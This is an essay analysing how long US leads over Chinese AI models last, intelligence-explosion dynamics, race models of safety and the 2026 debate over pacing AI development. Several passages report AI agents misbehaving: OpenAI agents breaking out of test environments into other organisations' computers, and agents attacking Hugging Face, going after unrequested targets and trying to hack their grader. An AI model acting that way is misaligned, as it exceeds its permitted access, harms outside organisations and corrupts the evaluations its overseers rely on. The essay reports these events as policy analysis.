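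A trend line can also underestimate how long a lead will last. Fortune (2026) reports Arena scores from Stanford University's AI Index. These scores rank models by how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. The best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points in May 2023 and by 39 in March 2026. On the usual scale for such scores, a 300-point lead means that people prefer the stronger model about 85 per cent of the time, and a 39-point lead means about 56 per cent. A straight line through those two gaps reaches zero in August 2026, but on the index that Raschka used, the best open-weight model was still behind in December.

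Some statements are too vague to check. According to TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis suggested in January that closing the gap was a matter of months rather than years. He could have meant that Chinese models were months behind, which matches the measurements, or that they would catch up within months, which they had not done by December.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says the United States may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightens chip controls and stops distillation. Later measurements can test this claim. Only the low end of that range falls within the leads Epoch AI has measured since 2023, so the claim requires a reversal of recent history. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both policies.

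### Why six months could be worth years

The formula estimates how long a lead lasts, but not how much progress a rival would miss. A six-month lead today is worth six months of progress at today's pace. It would be worth more if AI research sped up, and AI systems already do part of that research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures that its AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

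An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do research faster, until years of progress fit into months. Whether this can happen with a fixed number of chips depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the growing AI workforce more than makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find, and slows if *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that, once AI did all the research, such returns would make progress ten times faster than today within about a year and a half, if nothing else slowed it down.

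Suppose the leader's pace rises smoothly to ten times today's over 18 months, and a rival follows the same path six months later. After 18 months, the leader has made 5.9 years of progress at today's pace and the rival 2.4. The rival is still only six months behind, but the gap has grown from half a year of today's progress to 3.5 years. This is the strongest argument that a short lead could be decisive, provided the leader's forces could put its researchers' work to use within those six months.

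Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also predicts that self-improvement will widen the gap in ability between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes it more likely that one side wins everything.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that the feedback loop needs two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research each chip can do on tasks that AI has mastered. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Neither can replace the other, since many weak researchers do not add up to an outstanding one.

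The tasks that only people can do limit how much AI can help. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks, even unlimited copies of it can multiply research output by at most

(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*))

where *σ* measures how easily progress on one task makes up for slow progress on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and more than 350 when it can do nine-tenths. The first half of automation therefore matters much less than the last tenth.

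Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both efficiency and capability exceed one. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, though the efficiency figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. An intelligence explosion happened in 49 per cent of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty, and published estimates of that rate differ by about a factor of ten. The model leaves out any shortage of chips for training and experiments, so 49 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low.

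### Chips, time and followers

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a larger AI workforce might not speed up progress much if chips are scarce. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an explosion is possible only if research labour can substitute for chips. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that no explosion is possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they must grow that way. If they must, six months is less likely to bring years of progress, but the American lead may last longer, because a rival can copy a method much faster than it can get chips.

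Each cycle of AI improving AI also takes time. Forethought shows that progress cannot approach infinity in a finite time unless each cycle keeps getting shorter. Training runs can take three months or more, so a six-month lead may amount to only two generations of models. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Delays add up over several cycles. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that waiting 60 days before using each new model for research would postpone superintelligence by about four months.

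Followers may gain from the leader's models as well as from their own. Whitfill, an economist who studies AI research, imagines OpenAI using GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A follower could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without paying for the earlier steps. A developer can prevent this by keeping its best models for its own staff or limiting how much outsiders can use them. It would lose sales, but its incentive to do this grows as the models become able to do more research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slower leader also gives Chinese companies less to distil or steal.

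A private model can still be stolen. If the median time to a leak is two years, as assumed here for illustration, the chance of a leak is 16 per cent in any six months and about 40 per cent over the 18 months of the example. The risk might rise during an explosion, because the model would be more valuable to a thief. A thief with the weights would also have an automated researcher, though a shortage of chips would limit how many copies the thief could run.

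A lead could also last without any explosion. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that sustains itself because a country uses AI across its economy and reinvests the gains in more AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on RAND's model, suggests that better deployment and infrastructure may be enough to create such a lead even if rivals have equally good AI models. RAND's model includes only two blocs and no allies, and the essay presents its results as patterns rather than forecasts.

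### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers do not yet agree on how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic described its overall speed-up with Claude Mythos Preview as "well short of" twofold, although its staff reported being about four times as productive. These figures can both be right, because progress depends on chips as well as people. Estimates differ on how productive staff would have to become for overall progress to double:

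| Estimate by | Staff speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|
| METR, which tests AI models | About 3.5 times |
| Redwood Research, an AI safety group | About 5 times |
| AI Futures Project | About 8 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times |

METR (2026) guessed in July that overall progress could double in the next year or so. The other three figures come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which rejects Anthropic's estimate as far too high. The estimates may define a speed-up differently. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it.

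The most useful number would be how quickly the computation needed for a fixed set of tasks falls, measured the same way at several companies over several years. If the computation needed falls faster as AI does more of the research, while the supply of chips for experiments stays constant, the case for an explosion becomes much stronger. If it falls no faster, the limit is probably chips or the tasks humans still do. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report these figures and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. Outsiders cannot work these out from released models.

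Public tests can also help, but only if the forecaster tracks the gap in ability, because the lag in time stays at six months throughout the 18-month example. On Epoch AI's index, the leaders used to gain about 16 points a year, so a six-month lag meant a gap of about 8 points. If they sustained the fastest rate in Anthropic's estimates, 67 points a year, a rival six months behind would trail by about 34 points.

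If the gap grows towards 34 points over the next year or two, that would support the view that a short lead can be worth years of progress. If it stays near 8 points while both sides speed up, that would suggest that followers absorb the leaders' progress almost as fast as the leaders make it. If the leaders return to gaining 16 points a year, the jump in 2026 probably came from a single good model.

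## Do short leads encourage shortcuts on safety?

Short leads encourage shortcuts on safety when competitors believe that whoever finishes first will gain a large, lasting advantage. If they expect their rivals to have the same technology a few months later, they have less reason to hurry. Mathematical models of races show when each effect should be stronger. In practice, governments and companies act on what they believe about a rival's progress, and they have sometimes been badly wrong.

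### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own working AI at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

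Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can still win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That gamble is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up has no reason to gamble as long as

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

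The leader does best by choosing the highest safety level that still deters the runner-up from trying to win. That level is the margin Δ divided by the enmity *e*, or 1 if the margin is larger than the enmity. With a margin of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6. If it chose 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety level of nearly 0.5, a better payoff than the 0.4 it would get by losing. If the margin halved to 0.15, the leader's safety level would also halve, to 0.3.

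The chance of disaster also depends on how much the teams differ in ability. Armstrong and colleagues assume each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*, so a large *µ* means skill matters more than risk-taking. The table applies their formulas to *µ* = 2, where the range of abilities is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
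|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When no team knows anything, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. With *µ* = 2, five teams and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 2/5, so the risk is 60 per cent. In this case, more teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous.

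A race also becomes more dangerous when teams know how strong they and their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety. Without that knowledge, a team can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams had almost none of this knowledge, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test results for new models, so each has a fair idea of how close its competitors are.

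These patterns have exceptions. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own abilities, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats several others. At *µ* = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. When skill and enmity both matter little, the race can be safer if teams know one another's abilities than if they know only their own.

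The race model leaves out much that matters in practice. It has a single finish line and a prize that never expires. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but a developer that must stop work after an accident may fall behind a more careful one.

### When a small lead decides the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version two states compete, and a state with performance *k*₁ (its capability minus its safety) beats a rival with performance *k*₂ with probability

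1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. A state that leads by 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when *m* is 6 and 99 per cent when *m* is 50. Races usually become more dangerous as *m* rises, because a state gains more from each precaution it drops.

Decisiveness also affects whether public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than secrecy. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply to win. If *m* is low, the first effect is stronger and public knowledge is safer. If *m* and enmity are both high, secrecy is safer. In one of the paper's examples, with an enmity of 0.9, secrecy becomes safer at about *m* = 6.

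Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing a dangerous technology. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its own care protects it less. If two states contribute equally to overall safety, have an enmity of 0.9 and know nothing about their capabilities, each chooses 55 per cent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's safety mattered. AI is probably closer to this case. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers, and this did not depend on who was ahead.

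A longer lead is not always safer. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. But when enmity is high, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work. A follower with little hope of winning safely may gamble.

Nobody can measure decisiveness directly, so Emery-Xu and colleagues point to early nuclear research as a historical indication. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and in secret. That fits their theory, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would explain much of the change.

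### Three arguments from short leads

People who agree that leads in AI are short draw opposite conclusions about safety. Some conclude that a leader has little time to spend on it. A country seven months ahead can spend seven months on precautions before its rival catches up, so if making its AI safe takes two years, it has to choose between safety and keeping its lead.

This argument assumes that losing the lead would be a serious loss, that each day spent on precautions delays the leader by a day, and that the rival keeps its pace when the leader slows down. The third assumption is doubtful for AI, because a follower that depends on copying slows down once the leader stops, as in Gan's model.

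Others conclude that short leads leave less to gain from rushing. If rivals can copy an advance within six months, coming first brings six months of exclusive use, which may not be worth a serious risk of disaster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that AI advantages are too short-lived to justify giving up regulation to stay ahead. This argument holds only if nobody can do anything irreversible in six months. It fails if a state can use its lead to gain access to a rival's networks and keep it for years, or if automated research produces years of progress in six months.

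In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety depends on the ratio Δ/*e*, and these two arguments concern different parts of it. Faster copying shrinks the margin Δ, which makes the leader less careful. It may also shrink the enmity *e*, because losing does less harm if the loser soon has the same ability, and this makes the leader more careful. If a margin of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 both halve, the leader's safety stays at 0.6. The effect of fast erosion on safety therefore depends on whether the harm from losing shrinks faster than the lead does.

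The remaining argument is that a short lead tempts its owner to act before it ends. Suppose that testing a new military system takes three months. Testing would use up 5 per cent of a five-year lead but half of a six-month lead, so an officer who wants to use the system has a much stronger case for skipping the tests when the lead is six months. The owner may also attack sooner, as in Axelrod and Iliev's model of cyber tools, where a tool that will soon stop working is not worth saving for later.

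This temptation matters only if the owner can field the ability before the window closes, expects to be worse off afterwards, and has an enemy that cannot benefit from seeing it used. Britain held back its radar-jamming foil for about eighteen months, largely because it feared that Germany would copy it.

### Racing against a misjudged rival

Americans began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared a German one. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to be used in the war, and Germany kept up only a small research effort. Allied intelligence officers learned this in November 1944, when they captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg.

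The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who left Los Alamos that winter, is the only scientist known to have resigned because Germany had no bomb. By then the project had other purposes, above all ending the war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to take the danger of a German bomb seriously. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as saying in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

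The army tested its first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany had surrendered. General Groves wanted the result in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin, which opened the next day, so he went ahead after a night of thunderstorms. The army did not warn people living downwind, and radioactive fallout reached them. The fallout is a clearer case of people accepting a risk to save time than the example Emery-Xu and colleagues use, the physicist Edward Teller's fear that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They think Teller remained worried until after the test, but Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, later insisted that calculations had ruled this out.

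The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was an imaginary Soviet lead. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that he hoped the Americans would believe they were far behind and give up the race. But he offered no proof, and the US Air Force, which privately expected the Soviets to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, pressed for more of its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles, compared with its own 40.

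The Air Force put its first Atlas missiles on alert in 1959 while it was still testing them. In 1963 and 1964, explosions during fuelling exercises destroyed four Atlas silos. Liquid oxygen would have been dangerous to handle at any pace, so haste was probably not the only cause. The buildup continued after the mistake came to light, and by 1965 the United States had more than a thousand long-range missiles.

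In both cases a belief about the rival started the race, and better information did not stop it because by then the programme had money, staff and new reasons to continue. Since 2023, prominent Americans have more often made the opposite mistake about AI, overstating their country's lead over China. That error should make them less inclined to rush, but it could also lead them to slow down more than their actual lead allows.

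### Promises that depend on competitors

AI companies' own safety rules now take competition into account. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous models. The clause allows OpenAI to relax those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the decision publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

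Anthropic's policy at the time contained a similar provision. In February 2026 it went further and dropped its promise to stop training stronger models whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

The reasoning behind such clauses is that a company adds little danger if a criminal could get the same help from a competitor's model. This holds for misuse by customers if the two models are equally dangerous. It does not hold for accidents inside the company, because a competitor's carelessness does not make the company's own escaped agents less harmful. The clauses also allow one reckless release to lower safety standards across the industry, much as each team in Armstrong and colleagues' race model responds to the others' safety cuts.

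A lead can also give a developer time to be cautious. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to a few dozen companies and organisations that look after important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. That head start lasted four to five months, until Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

Anthropic could withhold Mythos Preview only because it was ahead. If a competitor had been selling an equally capable model without safeguards, withholding it would have protected nobody. Anthropic's lead may have been shorter than the release dates suggest, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking, the same month. But the public version of GPT-5.5 refused many hacking requests, so it helped attackers less than GLM-5.3 did.

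### The dispute over slowing down

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September 2026, partly in response to an attack by a group of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

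Amodei thought earlier proposals for a pause, such as the one in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that an extra year or two would be very useful with today's models. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and a limit on the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators that access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

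An extra year or two is longer than most estimates of the American lead. If Chinese companies did not slow down as well, American companies would probably lose the lead before the time was up. Amodei's plan therefore depends on China also choosing to slow down or on some other way of holding it back.

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. In *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Superville and Tang report that he did not want to give up the American edge over China and thought winning would itself help with the risks. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and told reporters, "Whoever wins AI wins." If that were true, the race would be highly decisive, and Emery-Xu and colleagues' model would predict deep cuts in safety. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), Garekar writes that Trump's allies called the concerns overblown or self-serving,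 and that major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. The accord does little to reduce the incentive to rush, because a company that cuts corners breaks no law. The White House also agreed that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

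The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition worsens the dangers but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leader would benefit from a slowdown that kept the current ranking in place. However, Altman and Musk also supported the idea, and neither had a lead over Anthropic to protect.

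On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. To limit speed, it would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks and adopted its own 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

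Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that these steps would gain very little time. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, gave median estimates of how long each step would delay both AI that can do all AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
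|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The group expects the six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Anthropic continued its other research, so when training begins it can use what its researchers have learned in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. These figures come from the group's own simulation of AI progress and are very uncertain, but even a postponement ten times as long would be about a month.

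Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time is necessary. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, so the United States needs an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He thinks it should resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while finding ways to slow China down. In July his group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as described in Axios' *First look* (2026).

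The length of the lead determines which of these plans is possible. With a lead of a few months, a country acting alone has time for short waiting periods and extra testing. A delay of several years is workable only if its rival agrees to one too, or if the lead matters less than most people in the debate assume.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts Amodei's answer to the objection about China, which is that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, such as tighter chip controls. He is less persuaded by Anthropic's strategy of raising industry standards by staying in the lead. He argues that this also pushes competitors to build superintelligence faster, and he considers Anthropic's own standards far too low.

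### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack argues that the United States can slow down, because he thinks its real advantage is compute. He uses "slowing down" to mean keeping research on new models below its maximum speed, for example by limiting the chips companies use for it, while continuing to use existing AI as widely as possible.

He first raises the possibility that a steadier pace would not slow a company down. In 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a more careful company might have moved just as fast. This is a good objection to race models that assume every precaution causes delay. But the evidence comes mainly from one company. It shows that accidents can set a company back, but not that slower work would have prevented them.

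He mainly argues that the leading American developers can slow down and still keep up. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives 1.9 times the research speed, so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. An American company with 3.5 times its Chinese counterpart's compute could match that company's speed with 29 per cent of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice its rival's research compute, it would still advance about 1.4 times as fast.

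Parrack adds that the chips held back from research would be useful elsewhere. If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and China uses half of its unit for research, a single American company could match that research with half a unit. This would leave 8.5 American units for running AI workers against China's 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. If four American companies each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would still be 14 to one.

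Parrack lists three objections. China might pool its compute in one project while American companies remain divided. Export controls might fail during the slowdown. The United States might also lose its lead by accident.

Pooling is the easiest to test with numbers. The table assumes that four American companies share the country's compute equally, that all of it goes into research, and that China pools all of its compute. The last row also assumes that China rents half a unit of American-owned compute abroad. The last column shows how long an American company would need to catch up if it had fallen six months behind.

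| Case | American company's compute relative to its rival's | Research speed relative to its rival's | Months to make up a six-month deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack's comparison of single companies | 3.5 | 1.9 | 7 |
| China pools its compute | 2.25 | 1.5 | 12 |
| China pools and rents abroad | 1.4 | 1.2 | About 30 |

In the first two cases, an American company could halve its research compute and still keep pace with China, but in the last it would fall behind. Pooling alone therefore doesn't refute Parrack's argument, but pooling combined with large-scale renting or smuggling nearly does. American companies could respond by pooling their own compute, though antitrust law might make that difficult.

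A failure of export controls would shrink the compute advantage. Slowing down doesn't cause such a failure, but it means the controls have to work for longer. If American compute doubled every year and Chinese compute tripled, a nine-to-one American advantage would fall to less than three to one after three years. These growth rates are hypothetical, and Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow little over the next two or three years. A slowdown of a few months is therefore a much smaller risk than one that lasts until 2040.

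The United States could lose its lead by accident because it doesn't know exactly how long the lead is. Estimates of the lead over the same Chinese model have differed by six months, and neither country sees the other's unreleased models. A government that slowed by seven months, believing it had seven months to spare, could find itself behind. Theft of its models could also erase the lead overnight. Parrack sees this risk as a reason to slow down, because companies need time to protect their models from foreign intelligence services. But RAND estimates that the strongest protection would take years, so a pause of a few weeks would not be enough.

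How much this matters depends on how much advantage a lead gives. If *Against racing to AGI* is right that a slight lead may not be decisive, rivals could catch up with the United States without disaster, and its larger number of chips would still let it run many more AI workers. But people who expect AI research to speed up sharply fear losing even a few months of a lead.

Parrack's figures are least reliable in that situation because they assume that both companies have equally good AI. If AI does most of the research and China's is better, each Chinese chip produces more research than each American one, and the American company would need more than the seven months in the table to catch up. Its compute protects it well against losing the lead gradually, while both sides' models are still close, but less well against a sudden Chinese jump.
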